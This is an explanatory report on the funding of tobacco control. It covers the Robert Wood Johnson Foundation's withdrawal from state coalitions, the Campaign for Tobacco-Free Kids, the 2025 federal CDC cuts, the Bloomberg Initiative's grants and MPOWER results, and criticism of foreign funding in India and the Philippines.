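Bloomberg eventually replaced RWJF as CTFK's main funder. When CTFK expanded abroad, it joined Bloomberg's initiative as a partner. Grantable's *Campaign for Tobacco-free Kids*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $185.8 million in grants to CTFK from 2020 to 2024. Bloomberg's foundation gave $161.4 million, or 87 percent, and the Gates Foundation gave 9 percent. CTFK seems to depend even more on one donor than it did in 2005, when RWJF covered two-thirds of its budget. The two shares are not quite comparable, because Grantable's figures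 leave out gifts from individuals.

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Board of Directors* lists among its members the president of the Cancer Society's advocacy arm, a program head from Bloomberg Philanthropies, and Mike Moore, who took part in the 1997 talks as Mississippi's attorney general. A separate but affiliated 501(c)(4) group, the Tobacco-Free Kids Action Fund, now does much of the lobbying. Yolonda Richardson succeeded Myers as president in 2023. CTFK has also moved into food policy, injury prevention and other health issues through its Global Health Advocacy Incubator.

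The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids still devotes a large part of its work to tobacco in the United States. In July 2026 it announced that health groups, pediatricians and parents were suing the FDA for letting companies sell unauthorized e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches (*Public Health Groups, Pediatricians and Parents Sue FDA Over Policy*, 2026).

In its 2024 tax year, CTFK took in $34.3 million, spent $48.7 million and had $68.7 million in assets, according to ProPublica's *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids*. Holdings' profile, *Campaign For Tobacco-Free Kids*, gives an income of $78 million but no year. The two income figures probably differ because of the timing of large grants, since a charity often records a multi-year grant as income in the year the donor commits it. Spending is a better measure of CTFK's size. The $15 million it spent in 2005 would be about $24 million in 2024 dollars,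 so it now spends roughly twice as much as it did when RWJF was its main donor.

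## What happened to the state coalitions when Robert Wood Johnson withdrew?

When RWJF's money ran down, CTFK eventually found another large donor in Bloomberg, but the SmokeLess States coalitions do not seem to have found a comparable one.

Risa Lavizzo-Mourey, a physician who succeeded Schroeder as RWJF's president in late 2002, decided in 2003 to wind down the tobacco programs and turn to childhood obesity. She later explained her wider strategy in *Battling childhood obesity in the US*, an interview with Miller and Taliento for the consultancy McKinsey. She said the foundation had "way too many strategic objectives," perhaps 36, and more than 2,500 grantees who were often working toward different ends. By the time of the interview, around the start of 2009, she had cut these to seven areas and 1,244 grantees. She favored areas where progress would make people healthier and help with costs.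 Her main example was childhood obesity, for which RWJF had promised $500 million in 2007. Inside Philanthropy's *So Long, Stay Well* adds that she wanted the foundation to look beyond medical care to the social and economic causes of poor health.

These are good reasons to do fewer things, but they don't explain why RWJF chose to cut tobacco. Its spokesman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2005 that tobacco was still the leading preventable cause of death, and the foundation had spent more than a decade learning how to reduce smoking. Lavizzo-Mourey did mention that RWJF had fought the tobacco companies, whereas it needed food companies as partners against obesity. She did not say that this made obesity more attractive, though it may have done so for a board that had once worried about how tobacco companies would react.

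The obesity work also had modest results. According to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Risa Lavizzo-Mourey Stepping Down as President and CEO of RWJF* (2016), the obesity rate among people aged 2 to 19 leveled off at 17 percent. Among children aged 2 to 5, it fell from 13.9 percent in 2003–04 to 8.9 percent in 2011–14. That comparison starts about three years before the $500 million commitment, so it cannot show whether the money did more good there than it would have in tobacco control.

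### How the programs ended

RWJF does not seem to have canceled any tobacco grants. Lavizzo-Mourey said of its multiyear grants in general, "we don't want to pull back once we commit." The foundation let the tobacco programs run out one at a time.

| Program | End |
|---|---|
| CTFK's $50 million grant | March 2004 |
| SmokeLess States | June 2004 |
| CTFK's last grant of the period, $14 million | 2007 |
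| Smoke-Free Families | 2008 |
| Tobacco Policy Change | December 2010 |

The Tobacco Policy Change program began the month SmokeLess States ended. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation meant it for people tobacco policies had been slow to reach, including those on low incomes, communities of color, tribal nations and LGBT people. It helped organizations in 33 states build coalitions, each around a policy that research had shown to work.

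According to Open Philanthropy, the program cost about $12 million and was funded from 2004 to 2008. The last grants presumably ran until 2010. Over six and a half years, that comes to less than $2 million a year, or about $56,000 per state, compared with about $200,000 for each SmokeLess States coalition.

Evaluators at the City University of New York credited 21 grantees with putting comprehensive smoke-free laws into effect, nine with contributing to higher tobacco taxes, and four with helping to increase Medicaid funding for treatment. That is a lot for $12 million, but RWJF had looked for groups with advocacy experience, so earlier funders may deserve some of the credit. Open Philanthropy also found little explanation of how the grantees had brought about the changes, and it had the same complaint about SmokeLess States.

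### What became of the coalitions

RWJF's outside reviewers, who interviewed more than 50 staff members, grantees and collaborators, concluded that the coalitions tended to fade away after the funding ended. Open Philanthropy's summary of their report doesn't give the number of coalitions that closed, shrank or found other money, and nobody seems to have published a study that followed all 50 coalitions.

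The coalitions lost their grants while other funding for tobacco control was also falling. In November 2004, Schroeder and others discussed the state of the movement on a panel at the American Public Health Association's annual meeting. The panel's abstract lists the end of SmokeLess States alongside shrinking support from the health charities and cuts by state legislatures, which had virtually eliminated the Massachusetts program. It warns that federal money "cannot fill the void."

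The loss of charity support was especially serious because the charities had supplied much of the coalitions' matching funds. The charities also had less reason to give once their contributions no longer brought in RWJF money.

South Carolina's history suggests that a coalition's fate depends on more than one funder. According to *Shifting Attitudes Towards Tobacco Control in Tobacco Country* (Sullivan, Barnes and Glantz, 2009), the state coalition created by ASSIST, a federal program, broke up in 1997, two years before the program ended. Advocates formed a new coalition in 2001, but it got 83 percent of its money from the state health department, which limited its advocacy. Between 2005 and 2008, health charities and national organizations increased their support for the state's advocates. Towns and counties passed 21 smoke-free ordinances between May 2006 and December 2008. In 2008 the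 legislature voted to raise the state's cigarette tax, the country's lowest at 7 cents a pack, by 50 cents, but the governor vetoed the bill.

South Carolina's advocates achieved more in the four years after SmokeLess States ended than in the years before. The study's summary does not name the national organizations, and some of their money could have come from RWJF's smaller program. We also can't infer from one state what happened in the others, particularly those whose coalitions had relied heavily on RWJF.

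Some local coalitions had public money instead, but they could lose that too. In Indiana, an independent state agency supported community coalitions from 2000 and reduced smoking with less than 20 percent of the funding the CDC recommended. The legislature abolished the agency's board in April 2011 despite broad public support for the agency's work (Jay, Torabi and Spitznagle, *A Decade of Sustaining Best Practices for Tobacco Control*, 2012).

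### The plateau from 2004 to 2009

Adult smoking fell for several years and then barely changed between 2004 and 2009. It reached a low of 19.7 percent in 2007 and rose slightly afterward. Because the plateau began in the year SmokeLess States ended, it is tempting to blame RWJF's departure, but several other things happened at about the same time:

- Fiscal 2002 to 2004: States cut their spending on smoking prevention from $749.7 million to $541.1 million, according to CTFK figures in Education Week (2004).
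- 2002 to 2004: Teenage smoking, which had been falling since 1997, hardly changed. HealthDay's *Teen Smoking Levels Off as State Spending Falls* (2005) reports that cuts to state television campaigns may have been a factor.
- 2003: The American Legacy Foundation received the last payment from the fund that had supplied 80 percent of its income, a loss described by Youth Today.
- July 2003: Minnesota cut its tobacco program from $23.7 million a year to $4.6 million, which the CDC says ended a campaign aimed at young people.
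- June 2004: SmokeLess States ended.
- 2009: States cut prevention spending by another $103 million, or more than 15 percent, according to The Nation's Health's *States failing to adequately fund tobacco prevention programs* (2010).

The stall among teenagers began before RWJF withdrew, so the withdrawal cannot have started it. The states' cuts between 2002 and 2004 were about 20 times as large as the yearly budget of SmokeLess States. RWJF was still funding coalitions when the states made those cuts, and the coalitions could not prevent them. Tobacco companies also more than doubled their marketing spending, from $5.7 billion in 1997 to $12.5 billion in 2002.

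But the state cuts do not explain the plateau very well either, because adult smoking stayed flat even as state spending recovered. If a cut of $103 million was more than 15 percent, the states must have been spending as much as $690 million just before it, well above the 2004 figure.

The slowdown did not last. The adult smoking rate fell from 19 percent in 2011 to 10.8 percent in 2023, although RWJF's known tobacco grants after 2010 were much smaller than before. E-cigarettes may explain part of the drop in smoking, since they gave smokers an alternative.

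Laws are a more direct test than smoking rates, because the coalitions worked on policy. In May 2004 the SmokeLess States office estimated that strong workplace restrictions covered close to 30 percent of Americans. By July 2010, state and local bans covered 61 percent. The two figures may use different definitions, but smoke-free laws clearly kept spreading after RWJF's largest program ended. They might have spread faster if the program had continued.

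The effect of RWJF's withdrawal would be hard to test fairly because it left nearly every state at once, so no large group of states kept their grants. A researcher could instead compare coalitions that depended heavily on RWJF with ones that had plenty of other money. That would require data on each coalition's budget for several years before and after 2004, along with state spending, cigarette taxes and smoke-free laws. The researcher would also have to check that the two groups were making similar progress before 2004. The comparison should run for several years, since a coalition's closure in 2005 might prevent its state from passing a law in 2008.

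Some of the data already exist in *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts*, whose index of state tobacco control strength covers 1999, 2002, 2004 and 2006. North Carolina shows why the comparison has to include state spending. Its score fell from −0.27 in 1999 to −1.10 in 2002, after the state had used settlement money for other purposes, then rose to 0.63 in 2006, when more of the money went to tobacco control. Without the spending data, that rise might look like a benefit of losing SmokeLess States.

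### Which gains last without money

Smoke-free laws seem to be the most durable thing the coalitions helped win, because a ban does not lapse when a grant ends. Smoking bans covered virtually nobody in 1990, but by July 2010 they covered about 74 percent of Americans in restaurants and 63 percent in bars. Bans may still need defending, as in South Carolina's 2007–08 legislative session, when advocates had to defeat several preemption bills.

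Cigarette taxes lose their effect more gradually, because inflation reduces the real value of a fixed sum per pack. Montana's voters approved a tax of $1.70 in 2004. At 2.5 percent inflation a year, $1.70 would be worth about $1.33 after ten years and $1.04 after twenty. The tax would have to rise to about $2.79 by then to keep its original value, and raising it would probably take another campaign.

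Services and advertising can stop as soon as the money does, as Minnesota's youth campaign did. New Jersey cut its tobacco control program from $30 million a year to $10 million by fiscal 2004, and a later budget proposed eliminating the remaining $7.5 million or so, according to KFF Health News. The loss of expertise is less visible. Experienced staff take other jobs, and nobody left knows which legislators are open to persuasion. RWJF's decision in 2000 to pay only for policy work therefore probably made its departure less harmful, because less of the coalitions' work would have lasted if they had spent those final four years on health education.

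### RWJF comes back, on a smaller scale

In April 2013, RWJF gave CTFK $8 million for a three-year campaign to change local, state and federal policies. The Cancer Society and the Heart Association each added $1 million for state and local work, and RWJF matched their contributions. The campaign had familiar priorities, including higher tobacco taxes, smoke-free laws and insurance coverage for treatment. Lavizzo-Mourey, who had wound down the earlier programs and was still RWJF's president, said in the announcement that "smoking rates are still unacceptably high" (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2013).

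RWJF later adopted a ten-year strategy aimed at the groups that tobacco harms most, among them Black and Native Americans, LGBT people, people with low incomes, and residents of the South and Midwest. The strategy has much in common with Tobacco Policy Change. The evaluation group CCHE assessed it at about the halfway point in *RWJF catalyzes progress toward a more equitable commercial tobacco control movement* (2025). CCHE found that organizations close to these communities had become more visible in the national movement, but that small groups were still at a disadvantage in getting money and in deciding how the movement used it. The published highlights give no smoking figures, so they do not show whether the strategy has helped anyone quit.

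### The federal withdrawal of 2025

On April 1, 2025, the Trump administration sent layoff notices to the remaining staff of the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, the main federal office that helps states reduce smoking. Its grants to the states expired on April 28 without renewal. The states had four weeks' warning, compared with probably about a year for the SmokeLess States coalitions. Some legislatures had already passed their budgets and adjourned, according to the American Lung Association (2025).

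The Partnership to End Addiction, a charity, says the office sent most of its $240 million budget to the states each year. The Lung Association's state figures add up to only about $85 million. *Former CTP Director Says Tobacco Control Burden Shifts to States*, in Tobacco Reporter, gives the same total, with $70 million for programs and $15.1 million for quit lines. Even $85 million is about $1.7 million per state, more than eight times the average SmokeLess States grant before adjusting for inflation.

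| State | Federal share of tobacco control budget | Effect of the cuts in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 73% | A youth program, Raze, shut down |
| Rhode Island | 64% | A statewide network lost all its funding |
| Georgia | 50% | The prevention program shut down |
| Texas | 36% | The state program lost the money that paid all its staff |
| Virginia | 16% | The quit line was at risk of closing |
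| North Carolina | 15% | Only the quit line remained for adults |
| New York | 7% | The state tobacco control bureau lost 13 staff |

The federal share of a state's budget is a poor measure of the damage. Virginia got only 16 percent of its money from the office, but it spent all its own money on preventing youth tobacco use and relied on federal money for everything else. Some quit lines in other states cut back to one call per smoker or stopped offering free nicotine gum, according to Partnership to End Addiction. The CDC also dropped "Tips from Former Smokers," a national advertising campaign that had helped more than a million people quit since 2012, and calls to quit lines fell sharply.

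Unlike RWJF's grantees, the states could appeal to Congress and the courts. Congress kept the money in the budget, but the administration delayed it for nearly six months, according to the American Lung Association (2026). A law passed in January 2026 then required the health department to keep enough staff to carry out its duties under federal law.

As of August 2026, Congress had given the office $246 million, but nobody was working there. ABC News' *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (2026) reports that the employees were on paid leave while lawsuits over the layoffs continued. When a senator asked Erica Schwartz, now the CDC's director, whether she would restart the office's work, she replied, "I will always follow the law." The CDC had begun giving states some money to show old "Tips" advertisements but did not plan to make new ones.

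The states have not made up the difference. Their own spending on tobacco prevention fell by $36.2 million in fiscal 2026, to $728.6 million, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* (2026). The effect on smoking may be hard to measure, partly because the government stopped its 2025 survey of youth tobacco use early. Faust reported in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again* (October 2026) that the administration was again asking Congress for deep cuts to the health agencies and that Congress was set to refuse.

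## How does the Bloomberg Initiative work in low- and middle-income countries?

Michael Bloomberg began funding tobacco programs abroad as RWJF was winding down its own in the United States. As mayor of New York City, he had raised the cigarette tax, banned smoking in bars and restaurants, and run anti-smoking advertising campaigns. In August 2006 he announced that he would spend $125 million of his own money on similar work around the world. According to Fox News' *NYC Mayor Bloomberg Launches Anti-Smoking Campaign*, he reasoned from experience that governments act when they have better data, more focused health programs and "heightened political advocacy."

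Bloomberg was a dominant funder of tobacco control in developing countries from the start. According to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Michael Bloomberg Announces Grantees of $125 Million Initiative to Promote Freedom*, his gift more than doubled what all donors, public and private, were giving to fight tobacco use there. Governments there spent even less. The foundation's 2008 announcement, *Michael Bloomberg and Bill Gates Join to Combat Global Tobacco Epidemic*, cites a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that countries with 3.9 billion people together spent less than $20 million a year on tobacco control, while collecting more than $66 billion a year in tobacco taxes. Bloomberg's $62.5 million a year was more than three times what those governments spent.

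### From $125 million to $1.6 billion

| Announced | Commitment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | $125 million | 2 years | $62.5 million |
| July 2008 | $250 million | 4 years | $62.5 million |
| March 2012 | $220 million | 4 years | $55 million |
| December 2016 | $360 million | About 6 years, until the next round | $58 million |
| February 2023, for poorer countries | $280 million | 4 years | $70 million |
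| February 2023, for the United States | $140 million | 4 years | $35 million |

The total has grown mainly because Bloomberg keeps renewing his support, not because he gives much more each year. After inflation, the $70 million a year he promised poorer countries in 2023 was worth about a quarter less than the $62.5 million he promised in 2006.

These commitments add up to $1.375 billion, about $205 million less than the $1.58 billion total that Bloomberg Philanthropies announced in February 2023. Much of the difference probably went to the United States, where in 2019 Bloomberg began funding campaigns against teenage vaping in at least 20 states and cities. If all of it went there, the US share would be $345 million, or 22 percent of the total. However, the Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use's website, *Tobacco Control Grants Program*, describes the whole $1.58 billion as support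 for low- and middle-income countries.

The $20 million Accelerator Fund of June 2025 brought the total to $1.6 billion. The fund is for countries where tobacco control has stalled, either because they have no strong measures or because they nearly have them all (Bloomberg Philanthropies, 2025). The four-year funding round that began in 2023 ends in early 2027, and as of early December 2026 Bloomberg does not seem to have announced a renewal. A $20 million grant to the Initiative, listed in the Gates Foundation's *Bloomberg Philanthropies* (2023), ends at about the same time.

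### Who does what

Bloomberg did not build a large organization of his own. He gave the money to existing ones, each with its own job:

- **The WHO** advises governments and publishes a regular report on each country's tobacco policies.
- **CTFK** supports advocates and manages the grants for advocacy campaigns, a job it shares with its affiliate the Tobacco-Free Kids Action Fund.
- **Vital Strategies**, formerly the World Lung Foundation, manages grants that help governments and private groups build up their tobacco control work. It also helps countries produce advertising against smoking.
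- **The CDC Foundation**, a charity that supports the CDC, helps countries carry out national surveys of tobacco use.
- **The Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health** studies how to make tobacco control programs work better, and had already begun such work in China by 2006.
- **The University of Illinois at Chicago**, where Chaloupka did his research for RWJF, joined later and works on the economics of tobacco taxes.

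The International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease (The Union) managed the grants program with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids from 2006 to 2023 and supported more than 50 countries. Vital Strategies had taken over The Union's role by August 2023.

The Gates Foundation is a partner with its own program. In July 2008 it promised $125 million over five years for tobacco control, but only $24 million of that went to the Bloomberg Initiative. The foundation says it has now committed $498 million, mostly for Africa and Southeast Asia, and it divides the work with Bloomberg by region. It also pays for things that Bloomberg's grants program does not, such as helping tobacco farmers find other crops. In 2015 the two donors started a joint legal fund with $4 million, which deals with challenges under trade agreements.

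### MPOWER

In 2008 the WHO, with support from Bloomberg's foundation, published a package of six measures called MPOWER after their first letters. The table describes each measure and how widely governments had adopted it by 2025. Most of the figures come from *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people* (2025), a summary of the WHO's latest policy report by PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas. The count of surveys comes from a separate WHO report (2025) on trends in tobacco use.

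| Measure | What a government has to do | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **M**onitor | Survey tobacco use regularly and track its own policies | 166 countries have enough surveys to estimate a trend |
| **P**rotect | Ban smoking in indoor public places and workplaces | 79 countries, with a third of the world's people |
| **O**ffer help | Provide quit lines, advice and affordable treatment | A third of people can get quit services with the cost covered |
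| **W**arn | Put pictures of the harm on packs and run public campaigns | Picture warnings in 110 countries, with 62% of the world's people |
| **E**nforce | Ban tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship | 68 countries, with just over 25% of the world's people |
| **R**aise taxes | Make cigarettes less affordable | 134 countries have failed to do so |

All of the six measures except the ban on advertising were already part of Bloomberg's program in New York. The list also follows the parts of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty adopted in 2003, that aim to reduce demand for tobacco. More than 180 countries have joined the treaty, so an advocate with a Bloomberg grant can usually ask a government to keep a promise it has already made.

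The partners use this one list for funding, advice and measurement. A health ministry that wants to ban smoking indoors can apply for a grant to work on the ban, ask the WHO how to write it, and get a better rating in the WHO's report once the ban passes. Officials can compare their country with its neighbors, and Bloomberg can count results the same way everywhere. RWJF had done something similar in 2000, when it limited its state coalitions to three policies, but it had no official body to rate the states.

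One weakness of the arrangement is that Bloomberg also helps pay for the ratings. The WHO acknowledges his foundation's support for both its policy report and its report on tobacco use. Critics object to how much influence this gives one donor. The arrangement also makes it easy to overlook work that is not on the list.

Higher taxes are the measure with the strongest evidence. In March 2012 Bloomberg Philanthropies called them "the single most effective way to reduce tobacco use," and RWJF's research had suggested the same. Yet only three countries have raised their taxes to the WHO's recommended level since 2022. Picture warnings have spread much faster, from nine countries in 2007 to 110, probably because they cost governments almost nothing and do not make smokers pay more.

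### From an application to a law

The grants program holds two rounds a year. One is open to any low- or middle-income country. The other is only for ten priority countries with very large numbers of tobacco users: China, India, Indonesia, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Brazil, Ukraine and Mexico. Russia was one of the first five priority countries but is no longer on the list.

Government bodies, private groups, universities and think tanks can apply for grants, but individuals cannot. Private groups must not take money from tobacco companies. The Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use's *Call for Proposals Round 34* (2023) offered between $50,000 and $250,000 a year for six months to two years. The maximum grant is therefore $500,000, the same as in 2006, although inflation has since cut its value by about a third.

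Applicants first send in a short "project idea." Staff from CTFK and Vital Strategies score it out of 100:

- 20 points for how much the policy could reduce tobacco use
- 20 points for how many lives it could save
- 20 points for the political will to adopt it
- 20 points for the design of the project
- 10 points for the applicant's ability to influence the policy
- 10 points for its partnerships with other groups

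The managers receive hundreds of ideas in each round and accept only a few, according to *The Grants Process*, published by the Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use. They invite those applicants to write full proposals and score them again, this time also giving points for the budget and evaluation plan. Then they negotiate the terms. Bloomberg's foundation takes no part in choosing the winners, though applicants who want to work on something other than MPOWER policies have little chance.

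Every proposal must aim to change policy. The program does not fund school lessons, academic studies, surveys or treatment for smokers. It offers separate grants of up to $400,000 for helping people quit, and small grants for exposing the tobacco industry's tactics.

The Initiative provides legal, media and research help as well as grants. A health group campaigning for an indoor smoking ban, for example, can use its grant to pay staff to meet officials and build support. Lawyers funded by the Initiative can advise on the wording of the bill, and other partners can train journalists and help produce television advertisements. Survey teams go from house to house to find out how many adults smoke, so that a later survey can show whether the number has changed. If a tobacco company challenges the law, the Initiative may help defend it. Uruguay's president credited Bloomberg with helping his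 country win such a case.

By April 2013 the program had made 500 grants worth $100 million, an average of $200,000 each, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Bloomberg Initiative Marks Milestone in Global Fight Against Tobacco* (2013). Bloomberg had probably spent more than $400 million by then, so about three-quarters of his money was going to the partners' other work. The Campaign counted 32 countries that had passed smoke-free laws with the Initiative's support, 24 that had banned tobacco advertising, 21 that had adopted picture warnings and 12 that had raised tobacco taxes.

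By early 2026 the initiative had made 1,037 grants in 65 countries, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. CTFK had already reported more than 70 countries in 2013, so the two must count countries differently.

### Ukraine

Ukraine joined the WHO treaty in 2006, and the Initiative has supported its tobacco control work since 2007. Four multinational companies dominate the Ukrainian market. They lobby policymakers and finance outside groups, according to the *Ukraine Country Profile* on Tobacco Tactics, a website that tracks the industry.

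Ukraine's government raised excise taxes significantly, and The Union reports that smoking fell by 20 percent between 2010 and 2020, presumably in relative terms (for example, from 30 percent of adults to 24 percent). The WHO estimates that tobacco use of all kinds fell by about 14 percent in its European region and 19 percent worldwide over the same period, so Ukraine did better than the region but about as well as the world as a whole.

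In early 2022 Ukraine introduced a comprehensive tobacco control law, which tightened the rules for cigarettes and newer nicotine products. It came too late to have contributed to the fall in smoking before 2020. Higher taxes are a more likely cause, and Tobacco Tactics also credits them. Bloomberg's grantees may have helped bring about the tax increases, but as in Montana, the government also had its own reason to want the revenue.

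In a 2022 study of five Ukrainian cities, compliance with the country's smoke-free policy was between 80 and 85 percent. That is impressive for a country at war, though the study did not measure compliance in smaller towns. The effect of the 2022 law on smoking will be hard to measure because millions of people have left Ukraine since the Russian invasion.

### Indonesia

Indonesia has been a priority country from the beginning but has made much less progress. In 2008 Bloomberg's foundation reported that Indonesians spent two and a half times as much on tobacco as on education. By March 2012 it listed Jakarta among the large cities that had gone smoke-free, but Indonesia did not adopt a strong national smoke-free law until after 2022. Bloomberg's foundation also credits Indonesia with significant tax increases, but the Gates Foundation still sees room to raise tobacco taxes dramatically in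 the Southeast Asian countries where it works, including Indonesia.

Indonesia was also one of the few countries that had not joined the WHO treaty by 2025, so advocates there could not cite a treaty commitment by their government. The Gates Foundation observes that the industry has enormous influence on policy in countries that grow tobacco and make tobacco products, and Indonesia does both on a large scale. A grant of $250,000 a year can support a campaign, but it cannot replace farmers' incomes or the government's revenue from cigarettes. Bloomberg's program does not pay for farmers to switch crops, though doing so might have weakened one source of opposition.

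Boys make up 95 percent of Indonesia's teenage smokers. The Gates Foundation is now funding a marketing campaign, designed with teenage boys, to make tobacco less attractive to them. The campaign does not depend on the legislature, but it will end if the funding stops.

### Coverage on paper

The Initiative prefers to measure its success by the number of people who live under at least one MPOWER policy that meets the WHO's standard. Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use* reports that this number rose from 1 billion in 2007, or 15 percent of the world's population, to about 5 billion, or 65 percent. The WHO's latest figure, from June 2025, is 6.1 billion, or three-quarters of the population.

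This is progress, but "at least one" is a low threshold. A country where cigarettes are cheap and people smoke in every restaurant still counts if its packs carry large enough graphic health warnings. Only Brazil, Mauritius, the Netherlands and Turkey have adopted the full package. Another seven countries are one measure short, and 40 have no measure that meets the standard.

Grantees do not always apply the WHO's standard when counting their own results. The Union says it has helped 4.13 billion people in 28 countries through advertising bans. The WHO's figures imply that only about 2 billion people worldwide live under a complete ban, so The Union must be counting weaker ones.

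Even a law that meets the standard may not change much. Once a country has a smoke-free law, everyone there is counted as protected, whether or not bar owners obey it. To make the law work, the government has to send inspectors and collect fines for years. A Bloomberg grant lasts two years at most, and the program gives priority to new laws and policies. Compliance surveys like the one in Ukraine are a better guide than the number of people covered. Picture warnings have a similar problem, since the WHO warns that countries enforce them inconsistently.

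Taxes can also disappoint if they raise prices too little. Montenegro raised its excise tax on cigarettes by 73 percent between 2017 and 2024, but the average price rose by only 24 percent because the tax is just one part of the price. If that 24 percent is not adjusted for inflation, cigarettes may not have become more expensive in real terms, since prices in general also rose sharply. Tobacco use in Montenegro fell by nearly 7 percent between 2019 and 2022. The tax may have contributed, but a fall of that size over three years is close to the worldwide trend.

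### Has smoking fallen faster?

When Bloomberg announced the 2023 round, his foundation reported that the global smoking rate had fallen from 22.7 percent in 2007 to 17.5 percent. By 2025 it was reporting 22.8 percent for 2007 and 16.4 percent for 2023. The 2007 figure probably changed because the WHO recalculates the whole trend whenever it adds new surveys. The WHO's broadest measure, which includes chewing tobacco and other smokeless products, fell from 26.2 percent of people aged 15 and over in 2010 to 19.5 percent in 2024.

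The foundation also points out that companies sold about 820 billion fewer cigarettes in 2024 than in 2012. World sales peaked around 2012, six years after the Initiative began, so this comparison leaves out the years when Bloomberg was already spending money and sales had not yet fallen.

Tobacco use was declining before Bloomberg arrived, and the WHO's estimates show no sign that the decline sped up afterward.

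| Period | Relative fall in global tobacco use |
|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 11.3% |
| 2005–2010 | 10.8% |
| 2010–2015 | 10.4% |
| 2015–2020 | 10.0% |

The Initiative may still have had an effect, because the decline might have slowed much more without it as companies moved into poorer countries and incomes there rose. The WHO also estimates these figures with a model that fits smooth trends to scattered surveys, which could hide a sudden change. But anyone who credits the Initiative with a large part of the fall has to explain why the decline was slightly faster before it existed.

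The worldwide average also combines very different regional results. In the WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India and Bangladesh, tobacco use fell from 37.7 percent in 2010 to 23.4 percent in 2024. In its Western Pacific region, which includes China, Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines, it fell only from 25.8 percent to 22.9 percent. All six countries are priorities for the Initiative, which offered them the same package.

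## Who objects to Bloomberg's influence on tobacco policy, and are they right?

The Bloomberg Initiative pays people to change the law in countries where Michael Bloomberg has no vote and where millions of families earn their living from tobacco. Officials in India and legislators in the Philippines have objected that foreign private money was distorting national policy. Other critics, many of them researchers or vapers, complain that one donor has determined the movement's position on e-cigarettes. Tobacco companies benefit from both complaints and have paid for some of the criticism, but that doesn't settle whether the critics are right.

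### India's secret note

On June 3, 2016, the intelligence wing of India's home ministry sent top officials a three-page note marked "SECRET." Reuters later obtained it, and NDTV (2017) carried the story. The agency accepted that nobody could fault the aim of freeing India of tobacco. It objected to foreigners paying to lobby against "an established economic activity" that brought in nearly $5 billion a year for governments and, by its count, involved 35 million people. A chart in the note showed money going from Bloomberg's foundation to CTFK and then to five Indian groups.

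Their main example was the health warning on cigarette packs. A parliamentary committee had recommended that warnings cover 50 percent of the pack, but the health ministry wanted 85 percent. In 2016 the Supreme Court told the companies to comply with the ministry's rule. The note credits Bloomberg's charity with this result but does not explain how the charity lobbied.

It also leaves out much of the history. According to The Wire, a committee of the upper house had recommended 90 percent in 2013, another committee had backed 85 percent in 2015, and a state high court had ordered the health ministry to hurry. Bloomberg's grantees may still have helped, since lawyers for Indian health groups had been active in tobacco cases, but they were pushing for a change that judges and some legislators also wanted.

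Three groups got into trouble over foreign money for tobacco work.

| Group | What officials did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Public Health, Bengaluru | The home ministry refused to renew its foreign funding license in October 2016 | It went to court and still had no license in late 2018 |
| Public Health Foundation of India | The home ministry canceled its license in 2017 | It could take foreign gifts again from 2018, with permission for each one, and had its license back by February 2022 |
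| SEEDS, a small development charity | Delhi's government barred it from tobacco work in November 2018 | A new official reversed the order within weeks |

The Public Health Foundation's large foreign donor was the Gates Foundation, not Bloomberg. The home ministry punished the charity, accusing it of using foreign money to lobby on tobacco, sending money abroad and failing to declare all its bank accounts. The Hindu reports that the charity did the tobacco work in partnership with India's health ministry, and Scroll.in dates that partnership to 2010. When members of parliament asked for the reasons, the home ministry's written answer, *Foreign Funds to PHFI* (2018), mentioned only "alleged violations" of the foreign funding law.

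The SEEDS case is more awkward for Bloomberg because the man who objected supported tobacco control. S.K. Arora ran Delhi's tobacco program and had won a WHO award for it. He barred SEEDS because it had not told him about its foreign funding, according to Business Standard's *Delhi govt bars Bloomberg-funded charity body from tobacco control work* (2018). The head of SEEDS said he had submitted details of his plans months earlier and that Arora's office had lost them, but he declined to tell Reuters how much Bloomberg was paying. The Wire (2018) reports that SEEDS told the Delhi government some funding details were not immediately available because of its contract. Within three weeks Arora had lost the tobacco job, and his successor lifted the ban without giving a reason.

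Arora's question was fair. A donor that pays people to expose the tobacco industry's hidden influence should not let its own contracts slow down an official who asks who funds a policy adviser.

Two years into the federal investigation, The Wire had seen no report of malpractice by Bloomberg's foundation. By then several smaller groups had stopped their tobacco work and cut jobs. The government's concern about foreign money was selective, since in 2018 parliament exempted political parties from scrutiny of foreign donations going back to 1976.

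India has since tightened the rules for every charity that receives foreign money. Human Rights Watch (2026) objects that rules adopted on June 22, 2026 give the government sweeping power over these charities' activities and leadership. The rules also require disclosure of the ultimate donor, according to a briefing by ICNL (2026), which studies laws on nonprofits. A group that gets Bloomberg's money through CTFK will presumably have to name Bloomberg. The disclosure requirement would have answered Arora's complaint without shutting down any group.

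### The Philippine inquiry

In October 2020 the Philippine drug regulator held online hearings on rules for e-cigarettes and for heated tobacco products, which warm tobacco without burning it. Legislators asked whether the regulator had taken money from anti-tobacco groups. An official at first denied it, according to Manila Bulletin's *House calls for tighter measures against foreign interference in local policy making* (2021), but the agency then admitted receiving a grant from The Union, which was managing Bloomberg's money. Deogracias Savellano, a deputy speaker from a tobacco-growing province, and his colleague Estrellita Suansing called for an inquiry.

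The grant was for $150,430 and ran from February 2017 to June 2020. The most detailed account is the Philippine House of Representatives' draft committee report (2021). Rolando Enrique Domingo, who led the agency, testified that most of the money went on staff and that the agency returned 1.6 million unspent pesos, more than a fifth of the total. He said that no official had benefited personally and that the state auditors had found nothing wrong.

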